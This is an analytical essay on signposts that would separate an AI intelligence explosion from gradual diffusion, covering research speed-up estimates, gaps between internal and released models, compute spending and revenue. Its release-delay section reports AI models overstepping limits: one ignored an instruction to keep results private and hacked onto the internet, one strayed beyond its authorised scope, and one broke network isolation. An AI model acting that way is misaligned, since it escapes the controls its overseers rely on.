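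Two papers are a small sample, and scientists may judge harshly when someone else answers their own research question. But the study tests whether agents can produce worthwhile research, which code counts don't measure. In terms of the bottleneck calculation, these agents could do the engineering but not the remaining work that makes the research worthwhile.

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite the code of another research agent. The system, AIDE², tested each new version on AI engineering tasks and kept it only if it scored higher on data hidden from the agent being tested. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed their own agent over two years,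 and it scored 0.749. The improved agent also matched or beat the engineers' version on four benchmarks that were not used to select rewrites.

This feedback loop is real but narrow. AIDE² rewrote the code that controls how an agent searches for solutions and manages its memory, while the underlying AI models stayed the same. Of two further runs, one kept only two rewrites and the other only four. For the loop to strengthen itself, an improved agent must also be better at improving agents, and Srikanth and colleagues could not clearly show that it was. Weco AI uses research agents of this kind in production, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

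The two studies support Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will help most where results are easy to check. An intelligence explosion and gradual diffusion differ in whether the need for human judgement will then hold back everything else.

### Why METR discounts the twelvefold polls

The 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is far above Kwa's estimate. According to The Indian Express, the 12-fold figure is the average answer in informal Slack polls of people using the company's most capable internal model, and is double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5.

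According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for an individual is not the same as a gain for the company. A researcher who finishes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a reviewer or for chips to run an experiment.

The figure is also hard to believe as a measure of the whole job. For someone to become 12 times as productive, the work that AI does not speed up must have taken less than a twelfth of their old working time, or about 8%. That has to cover meetings, waiting, and thinking about what to do next. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold uplift would make research almost 4 times as fast, which is above METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up, which ends at 3.

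The staff survey behind Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 had similar problems. It covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR also criticised its framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier studies showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Staff reported productivity gains of 30% to 700% from the same model, with a median of 100%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20% in February, the month of the model's release. Amodei and the median employee could both have been right, because he was estimating programme speed and the employees were estimating uplift.

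The doubling in the polls may still be more informative than the level, because bias that stays constant cancels out when the same people answer the same question twice. But enthusiasm for a new model can change between polls, and nobody has published enough about these polls to rule that out.

### Which measures separate the trajectories

Routine records would give better evidence than impressions. One metric that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026 is *capital's share* of research spending, which is the cost of compute for research divided by total research spending, including salaries. If AI takes over work from people, the share should rise.

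Capital's share of research spending should also rise if a laboratory buys more chips. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, which makes capital's share 75%. If it triples its compute to train larger models, the share rises to 90%, even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Laboratories have been expanding their compute quickly for years, so capital's share would rise under both an intelligence explosion and gradual diffusion.

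How laboratories use their chips is more informative. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that runs AI for a company's own staff with the compute that runs it for customers. Both should rise together if the company is only growing, but internal use should rise faster if AI is doing more of the research. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute running coding models, but that share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's research could also have become much more automated without becoming much faster.

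Time records would help answer the question Kwa leaves open. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts researchers' on-screen work into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Researchers will probably spend less time writing code in both an intelligence explosion and gradual diffusion. If they spend the saved time checking AI's work, checking is the new bottleneck. If checking then takes up less of their time while output keeps growing and quality holds up, that bottleneck is easing. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer and the effort of reading difficult output.

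The number of researchers a laboratory employs is of limited use as a signpost, because a laboratory could hire quickly right up to an intelligence explosion. Full automation would eventually let it employ fewer researchers, but until then AI may make each one more valuable.

A more direct approach is to ask who makes the important decisions. Chan and colleagues would survey staff after choices such as launching a training run or moving compute between teams, and ask whether they adopted AI's recommendation without much change. This measures the research judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. Honest answers would be hard to collect, because researchers may not want to admit how much they rely on AI and the answers would reveal a company's strategy. McCandlish says in ETV Bharat that METR concluded AI at Anthropic cannot yet make the most important contributions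 to model training on its own.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking *compute efficiency*, or how much less compute a laboratory needs each year to reach the same score. This measures the results of research whether people or AI produced them, so it needs to be read alongside AI's share of the work.

| Measure | Explosion-driven trajectory | Diffusion-driven trajectory | Value as a signpost |
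|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Rises | Rises | Very low |
| Capital's share of research spending | Rises | Rises while laboratories keep buying chips | Very low |
| AI-led share of research | Rises towards 100% | Rises, then stalls at work that needs judgement | Low now, higher above about 80% |
| Internal use of AI compared with customers' use | Rises sharply | Rises more slowly, or stays level | Moderate |
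| Time spent checking AI's work | Rises, then falls as AI checks itself | Rises and stays high | Moderate, after a delay |
| AI's part in major research decisions | Becomes decisive | Stays advisory | High, if staff answer honestly |
| Growth in compute efficiency | Speeds up and keeps speeding up | Stays near its old rate | High, after allowing for compute and staff |

The rise in Anthropic's AI-led share from under 1% to 26% is only weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory that had adopted its own tools well but was about to run short of good ideas could show the same rise.

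## Is the gap between internal and released models widening?

A lab can sell access to its best model, use it to help build the next one, or do both. Keeping the model private becomes more attractive as AI gets better at research, because each month of exclusive use could improve its successor, and competitors cannot learn from a model they have never seen. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds its January 2027 model mainly to use it for research but publicly cites safety, so an outsider would see only a safety delay.

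Faster progress widens the gap in ECI points even if the delay in months stays the same. An observer who has already counted the faster progress as evidence should not also count a gap that has grown in points but not in months.

Laboratories also have good reasons to release their models, since sales pay for chips and customers find faults that testers miss. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies recursive self-improvement as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic claims there that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, but even a company that believes this needs sales to pay for the research.

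### Release delays since 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and did not offer Claude to the public until March 2023. The Indian Express reports that METR's list of Anthropic's models includes an unreleased one from 2022, which may be that first version. AI could do very little AI research in 2022, so a long gap between training and release can occur without an intelligence explosion.

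For the newer models in this table, the listed delay often starts at the first public evidence that the model existed, so the true delay may be longer.

| Model | Trained, or known to exist | Release | Delay | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | About a year | Safety research came first |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months | Safety testing |
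| Claude Mythos Preview | By March 2026 | April 2026, to selected organisations | Weeks for them, longer for everyone else | Cyber misuse |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | By May 2026 | None by late July | At least 2 months | The model broke its restrictions |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | From 3 September, in stages | At least 27 days | Cyber misuse |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | Planned for October, then shelved | Open-ended | It strayed outside its authorised scope |
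| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 3 months | None published |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026 | None by 5 November | At least 1 month | None published |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026 | None by 5 November | Up to 2 months so far | None published |

The last three names are code names that Anthropic gave METR. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's three internal models were better than any the public had seen. So in early November, customers still could not buy a model as good as the one Anthropic had finished in July, a gap of more than three months. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but it did not close the gap.

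Three months is less than half of GPT-4's seven-month delay. The frontier was rising by about 8 ECI points a year in 2022 and 2023, so GPT-4's delay equals about 5 points of progress. Three months equals about 4 points at the industry's recent pace of 15 points a year, or about 7 if Anthropic used to improve at that pace and now improves 1.9 times as fast. The gap may therefore have grown in capability while shrinking in time, although Model 2's delay had not ended by November and could yet exceed GPT-4's.

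The table cannot establish a trend by itself. It contains only delays that became public, most of them because something went wrong or METR had unusual access. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many strong models they held back in 2024. A count of known unreleased models could rise simply because companies now disclose more.

The mathematics model shows how incomplete the record is. It was in the news in May, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI pulled it back over safety concerns in July. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. In October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which may have been the same one or a successor. If it was the same one, the delay before release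 had grown to at least five months.

Newer reports suggest that the gap was still large in late November. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises an Axios investigation which found that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. Axios based this on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Neither "far more capable" nor a single proof can be converted into months or ECI points. The proof may also partly reflect extra computing power, since a laboratory may use far more of it on one problem than any customer would.

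That last difference is a second kind of gap. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Even if this rough figure is far too high, a company could release every model on the day it finished training and still get much more research out of each one than anyone else.

### What internal models do to the measured trend

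Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a technical report that accompanied the model, put the company's speed-up at 1.7. Help Net Security covered the release on 8 October in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Four weeks later METR's estimate was 1.9. According to Infobae, METR explained that it had added data from new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

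The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, since METR's 95% confidence interval includes the earlier figure. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the increase adds 3 points a year. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more in September. That figure is only a minimum and could be consistent with either of the others, although the three seem to rise within six weeks.

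The Haiku card found a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest internal models, so Wildeford's claim that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included is too strong. Internal models are mainly useful for testing Ord's suggestion that much of the speed-up was a single jump at Mythos, which public models alone cannot rule out.

The table shows how far Anthropic's best model would be above a hypothetical past trend of 15 points a year in two scenarios. In the first, the rate of progress doubles in October 2025. In the second, the rate stays the same, apart from a jump of 8 points when Mythos arrives in April 2026.

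| Date | One jump of 8 points | Doubled rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 8 | 8 |
| July 2026 | 8 | 11 |
| October 2026 | 8 | 15 |

The two versions match in April, when Mythos appeared, and then diverge. The difference becomes large enough to measure between July and October, when models 2, 3 and 4 finished training. In October, someone who had to wait three months for each model would be comparing 8 with 11, while Anthropic could compare 8 with 15.

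The earlier dates favour a jump. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes Anthropic's scores as following a remarkably clear line until Mythos broke above it. A steady doubling from October 2025 should also have lifted models released before Mythos above the line. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old line. Taken together, the scores most naturally suggest that a larger model caused a jump in April and that faster progress followed. If so, October 2025 is a convenient place to split the data, but the lasting change may have come later.

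Anthropic's account of Mythos fits this. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that AI models had not helped significantly. Mowshowitz thinks the real change was that Anthropic had learned how to train a model of that size usefully. If AI help with research did start to matter, the effect should show up in the models that came after Mythos, and most of the best ones are unreleased.

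Adding internal models can also distort the trend unless every model on the chart is dated the same way. Suppose a company improves at a constant 15 points a year and releases each model three months after training it. If the chart dates public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, the newest internal models will appear three months early. They will sit almost 4 points above the trend line, and progress over the past year will look 1.25 times as fast as it was. This error alone could not produce a speed-up of 1.9, but it is larger than the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

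### Other reasons to hold a model back

A gap between internal and released models supports the explosion view only if research is the reason for it. If a release is delayed for another reason, what happens to the model inside the company and what ends the delay should also be different.

| Reason for the delay | Use inside the company | What should end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The model is worth more as a researcher | Heavy, and growing | A better internal model replaces it |
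| Customers could misuse it | Normal | Safeguards are ready, or the company has vetted its customers |
| The model itself behaves unsafely | Restricted or stopped | The company fixes the behaviour |
| There are too few chips to serve it | Limited by the same shortage | New chips arrive, or a cheaper version is ready |
| A later launch would sell better | Normal | The planned date, or a rival's launch |

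Concern about misuse best explains the restricted releases. Through Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview went first to organisations that could use it to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI gave customers GPT-6 Astra within about a month of publicly discussing its cyber risks, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In both cases outsiders got access before the public did, which a company trying to keep a research tool to itself would have little reason to allow.

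The gap is also harder to measure when a company releases a model but blocks some of its abilities. Anthropic tested its 5.5 models on multi-stage cyber operations with the safeguards switched off, and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges. Help Net Security cautions that such results don't necessarily reflect what users can do, because the public versions block some of this work. On a chart of the gap, Opus 5.5 counts as fully released from its launch date, even though most customers still can't use some of its abilities.

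**Unsafe behaviour** accounts for OpenAI's cancelled and withdrawn models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The mathematics model had already ignored an explicit instruction. OpenAI also restricted its own work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. The safety explanation would look like OpenBrain's if OpenAI had withheld these models from customers while running them at full capacity on research.

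A pause like that narrows the gap if releases continue, because released models catch up while internal development is stopped. At the industry's pace, eleven days of progress amounts to less than half an ECI point, so this pause had little effect. Business Today reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen its security, which also holds back the internal frontier. Safety concerns can therefore narrow the gap if they delay training, or widen it if they delay only release.

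Anthropic and OpenAI may soon make the gap much wider. Both companies are discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use only, or to release them only for purposes such as business software, science and mathematics. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* adds that some employees want training to stop. Neither company has announced such a policy. If one did, its gap would grow for as long as the policy lasted, and the size of the gap would be weak evidence of whether AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so a company that took safety seriously would have to limit its own use as well.

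**Cost and scarce chips** are plausible reasons for delaying the release of the largest models. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, so serving an expensive new model would mean serving less of something else. It has also been making its models cheaper to run, and says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Some of the months between training and release may go into reducing these costs, or into training a smaller model that can do most of what the large one does.

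Commercial timing is the least convincing explanation for Anthropic's delays in 2026. The company's revenue growth slowed to 45% over the three months of the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the quality of its models relative to OpenAI's. It was also preparing to sell shares, and a company in that position would normally want its best product on the market. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and still had not released it in November, so something probably outweighed the lost sales. It could have been the model's value for research, but safety work or a shortage of chips would also explain the delay, and Anthropic has not published its reasons.

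### Following the chips

A better test is whether a laboratory moves compute from customers to its own research while customers are still asking for more. This means giving up revenue, so it is better evidence of what the company believes the research is worth than saying that research is important, which every company does.

Anthropic's prospectus makes a rough version of the test possible. The figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates the items Anthropic does not report separately. The percentages for research and free access are calculated from the article's dollar figures.

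| Compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44% at most) | $2.38 billion (27% at most) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic more than doubled its spending on serving paying customers, so it did not reduce their compute in absolute terms. But only about a fifth of the additional spending went to serving them, while at least 70% went to training, research and internal use. If customers had kept their old share of spending, Anthropic would have spent $3.9 billion on serving them.

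Anthropic appears to give up a lot of revenue by using compute for research. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. Moving 1% of its compute from research to customers could have brought in about another $600 million in those six months, if the extra customers had paid the average price. They might have paid less, since the most eager buyers tend to be served first. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could presumably have moved some.

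Anthropic has to arrange computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could not quickly have bought more when its revenue grew 14-fold in a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55% over the same period. With a fixed supply of chips and a surge of customers, Anthropic had to choose how to divide the chips.

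Anthropic has passed the test on the simplest reading, because research gained share while demand was unmet, but three complications weaken that reading considerably.

Dollars spent on serving are a poor measure of what customers receive. If better software lets a chip answer three times as many requests, a company can spend a smaller share of its budget on serving and still give customers much more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 1,368% from a year earlier while compute and infrastructure costs rose by 300%. Some of that difference must come from customers paying more for each unit of compute, but some probably comes from efficiency.

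The largest category also mixes very different activities. It rises whenever a laboratory trains a larger model, as capital's share of research spending does, but it also includes the compute that runs Claude as a researcher. Only that compute is specific to the feedback loop, and every number in the table could be the same even if Anthropic had kept it constant.

Finally, the share of compute spending that goes to serving customers was already low in 2024, when AI wrote little of the laboratories' code. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, including about $2 billion on running models for users. That is 29%, close to Anthropic's 27%. A company that expects gradual diffusion might choose the same division, because customers can switch to a better model within days and falling behind is expensive. Anthropic's share for customers was unusually high in 2025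 and may since have fallen to a normal level for a leading laboratory.

A fair threshold would measure chip-hours, excluding training runs. It might be a rise of 10 percentage points within a year in the share that runs AI for a laboratory's own researchers, while the laboratory is rationing its customers. An explosion would make this rise likely, since research agents would be outcompeting customers for the same chips. The rise would be surprising if AI's help with research were fading. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of compute that writes internal code points in this direction, but nobody can check it against the threshold without knowing the starting share.

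The test also works only while chips are scarce. Anthropic has signed agreements for roughly $800 billion of additional computing capacity, and it warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. A laboratory with spare chips can give its researchers as many as they want without refusing customers, so it no longer has to make the choice that the test relies on.

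## Do revenue and business adoption lag behind capability?

If AI were improving explosively inside a few laboratories, the rest of the economy would struggle to keep up. One proposed signpost of an explosion is therefore a lag between what the best models can do and what customers use or pay for. Its main weakness is that Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual diffusion, also predict a lag, because they think firms will take decades to reorganise around AI however fast it improves. A lag can therefore distinguish an explosion from gradual diffusion only if its size or cause differs between the two.

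### The forty-year delay of the dynamo

The standard example of such a lag is electricity, which Narayanan also uses as an analogy for AI. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David looked to the history of the dynamo, or electric generator, to understand why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. At the turn of the century, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

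Electric motors worked from the start, but existing factories had been designed for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Making these changes often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still made money.

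This delay of about forty years arose without any feedback loop, since dynamos did not design better dynamos. Slow adoption of AI is therefore no evidence that AI is improving itself. David's account also ends with a surge in productivity, so weak figures in 2026 would not rule out strong ones later.

### What the laboratories earn

AI labs' revenue is multiplying every year, while the share of firms that use AI is rising slowly, so revenue and adoption need separate treatment.

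The most reliable revenue figures come from audited accounts. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express) summarises the annual results in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports on leaked audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. The quarterly figures in the table are less certain, especially OpenAI's, which come from press reports of what it told investors.

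| Period | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | – |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $13.1 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 14 times that of a year earlier. Quarterly growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, about the same pace as in the third quarter. At that pace, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

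OpenAI has grown more slowly from a larger base. Its revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports that its third-quarter sales nearly tripled from a year earlier.

Annualised figures deserve more caution than completed quarters, because a company chooses which recent sales to scale up to a full year. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says that OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. The lower figure fits better with a quarter in which it took in $10 billion, or $40 billion a year.

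### What most firms are doing

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025, and 22% in July 2026. If adoption follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies and continues at its recent pace, half of American firms will be using AI by about the end of 2029. Fitting the same kind of curve to both technologies suggests that AI is spreading roughly two and a half times as fast as electric motors did in the first two decades of the 20th century. But this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user if it uses AI at all, whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the work they did.

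Large firms are further ahead in adoption. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from the year before. In Narayanan's terms, adoption advanced without adaptation, at least judging by profits.

Even if the share of firms that benefit from AI stays flat, the firms already benefiting could be gaining more. Spending on AI also reduces profit before any benefit arrives, and the spending is now large enough for finance departments to notice. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

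### How a few customers can move revenue

Revenue can grow much faster than adoption if a few customers account for most of the spending. Suppose 17 out of 100 firms each spend $1,000 a year on AI, and one more spends $20,000. A year later, four more firms have started using AI, and the heavy user has increased its spending tenfold. Adoption has risen only from 18% to 22%, but the heavy user alone now spends $200,000, more than five times what all the firms together spent the year before.

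| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms spending $1,000 | 17 | 21 |
| Spending by the heavy user | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of firms using AI | 18% | 22% |
| AI company's revenue | $37,000 | $221,000 |

Revenue has risen sixfold, and 78 of the 100 firms have never bought anything.

Anthropic's revenue is somewhat concentrated among large customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so a customer that runs agents around the clock can multiply its bill without hiring anyone or opening a new account.

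Existing customers also account for much of the growth. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. If the retention figure covers the same period, those customers supplied about 60% of the increase.

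The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, so its growth comes partly from more firms spending heavily. These customers include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. But even if all 11,900 were American, they would be about 0.2% of the roughly six million US firms with employees.

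The Census figure has the opposite bias, because a corner shop counts as much as a bank with 200,000 staff. Firms that use AI probably account for more than 22% of employment. Some of Anthropic's biggest customers may also build its models into their own products, in which case one account could represent thousands of firms.

### More code, few more users

AI tools have spread furthest in software development, so it offers the best early evidence of what happens after adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools each developer used and when.

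Demirer and colleagues matched each new AI user with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. They did this because many developers who apparently did not use AI may have been using it privately. Both developers in a pair had to have been about equally active over the preceding 12 weeks, and the earlier one also had to be active at the matching date. The researchers ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI to check that the method did not show gains from adopting just any new tool.

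The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task alone.

| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
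| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues looked at app use in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, to varying degrees, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

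This is close to what the diffusion view predicts. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review it, package it and find a use for it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, lower than any value in Kwa's calculation for Anthropic. If the two start with equal weight and the human work stays constant, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

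The study is weaker evidence about the future. Autocomplete raised software releases by 10%, and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%, so better tools have led to more releases. Apps may also be failing to find users because people take time to discover them, which Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish from poor quality. They also did not measure software that companies write for their own use, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses.

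The result also doesn't fully apply to AI laboratories. A laboratory that writes a better training program can use it the same day. Code review may still slow the laboratory down, but it doesn't have to persuade the public to download the program, which is the last and largest obstacle in the app stores.

Matching cannot remove every bias. Someone may try an AI tool because they are about to start an ambitious project, and would have written more code anyway. This would make the estimated effects too large, so it gives no reason to think the true rise in releases was much above 30%.

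### Productivity in the wider economy

According to Demirer and colleagues' review, most studies of particular tasks find that generative AI raises productivity by 15–50%. Many of these studies tested early chatbots and autocomplete. The gain for the whole economy is much smaller because people use AI for only a small part of their work. Narayanan's slides put it at 0.125–0.875% of labour productivity, equivalent to a 25% gain on 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

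Those hours are from 2024, and people surely use AI more now. If they used it for 10% of hours with the same 25% gain, productivity would be 2.5% higher than without AI. Spread over three years, that is about 0.8 percentage points a year. American productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons, so a change that matters a great deal to the companies selling AI could go unnoticed in national statistics.

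More output also does not necessarily mean more value. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Amazon which found that language models tripled the number of new books released between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. App stores similarly have many more products, but usage has not increased.

### What revenue should be, given capability

Revenue becomes more useful as evidence when there is a forecast of how much a given improvement in AI should bring in. The AI Futures Project's rule of tenfold revenue for every 15 ECI points supplies one. For the leading developer's annualised revenue, it gives:

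revenue growth = 10^(ECI gain ÷ 15)

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have recently improved by 14 points a year, so the rule predicts that revenue will grow 8.6-fold annually. The table compares the rule's predictions with the companies' actual revenue.

| Comparison | Growth predicted by the rule | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | 8.6 times | 11.9 times |
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2025 | 8.6 times | 3.5 times |
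| Both together, 2024 to 2025 | 8.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 to end of October 2026 | 6.0 times | About 4 times |
| Both together, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 times | About 1.5 times |

The fourth row starts with OpenAI's $20 billion and ends with Anthropic's $81 billion because Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Only Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than the rule predicts, and it was gaining market share, which no company can do forever. The two companies' combined revenue has been growing more slowly than the rule predicts, so on this measure revenue does lag behind capability.

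A single quarter is not enough to conclude that the relationship between the ECI and revenue has broken down. The rule is rough, and the shortfall is smaller than it looks in the first years of the comparison. The AI Futures Project warns that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. It expected Anthropic's growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and the third quarter's pace was just below that. Errors in the ECI also affect the prediction. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1, for example, is 2.8 points wide, enough to change predicted revenue by a factor of 1.5.

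### Two sharper tests

The rule suggests two patterns that would be much more telling than a general lag.

Suppose a laboratory's best internal model gains 15 points in a year, but the best model it sells gains only 5. If customers pay for what they can use, revenue should roughly double instead of growing tenfold. This slower growth would be evidence of an intelligence explosion if the laboratory was keeping its best models for research despite customer demand, but little evidence if it was withholding them for safety.

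Alternatively, the frontier might gain only 3 points in a year, for which the rule predicts 60% revenue growth. If revenue instead grew fivefold, mostly from models more than a year old, customers would still be learning to use what they already had. Growth would then depend mainly on the speed of adoption, as it did during the decades when factories were rebuilding around motors that had been on sale for years.

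In both cases, the ECI provides much of the evidence. If frontier capabilities stall, that is evidence against an explosion regardless of sales. A stall could also mean that the whole industry is stagnating, but strong sales of old models would rule that out. In the first case, weak revenue would show how much the laboratory was giving up to keep its models private.

The record up to November 2026 fits neither pattern. Capability and revenue have both kept rising, though revenue has not grown quite as fast as the rule predicts. Revenue has not stalled, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have better models than the ones they sell. Their combined revenue grew by almost half in one quarter.

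Sales also seem to depend more on new models than old ones. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound in OpenAI's growth to demand for its recent models and its business products. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower quarter partly on customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, though he says demand may also be seasonal. If customers were mainly catching up with old capabilities, the latest release should affect sales less.

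But customers who switch to a better model may only be moving their spending from one AI company to another. The companies could use their billing records to break down revenue by model age, which would help, particularly if they separated new work from work moved from another model.

### Prices, free users and scarce chips

Revenue is price multiplied by use, and prices are falling. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) adds that GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October, costs half as much as two other models in the range. If a price halves and use triples, revenue rises by only 50%, so lower prices, rather than reluctant customers, may explain part of the shortfall against the rule.

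Revenue also leaves out most ChatGPT users. About 100 million people pay for it, or 8.5% of weekly users according to PYMNTS, so more than a billion use it for free. Even those who rely on the free version every day add nothing to subscription revenue.

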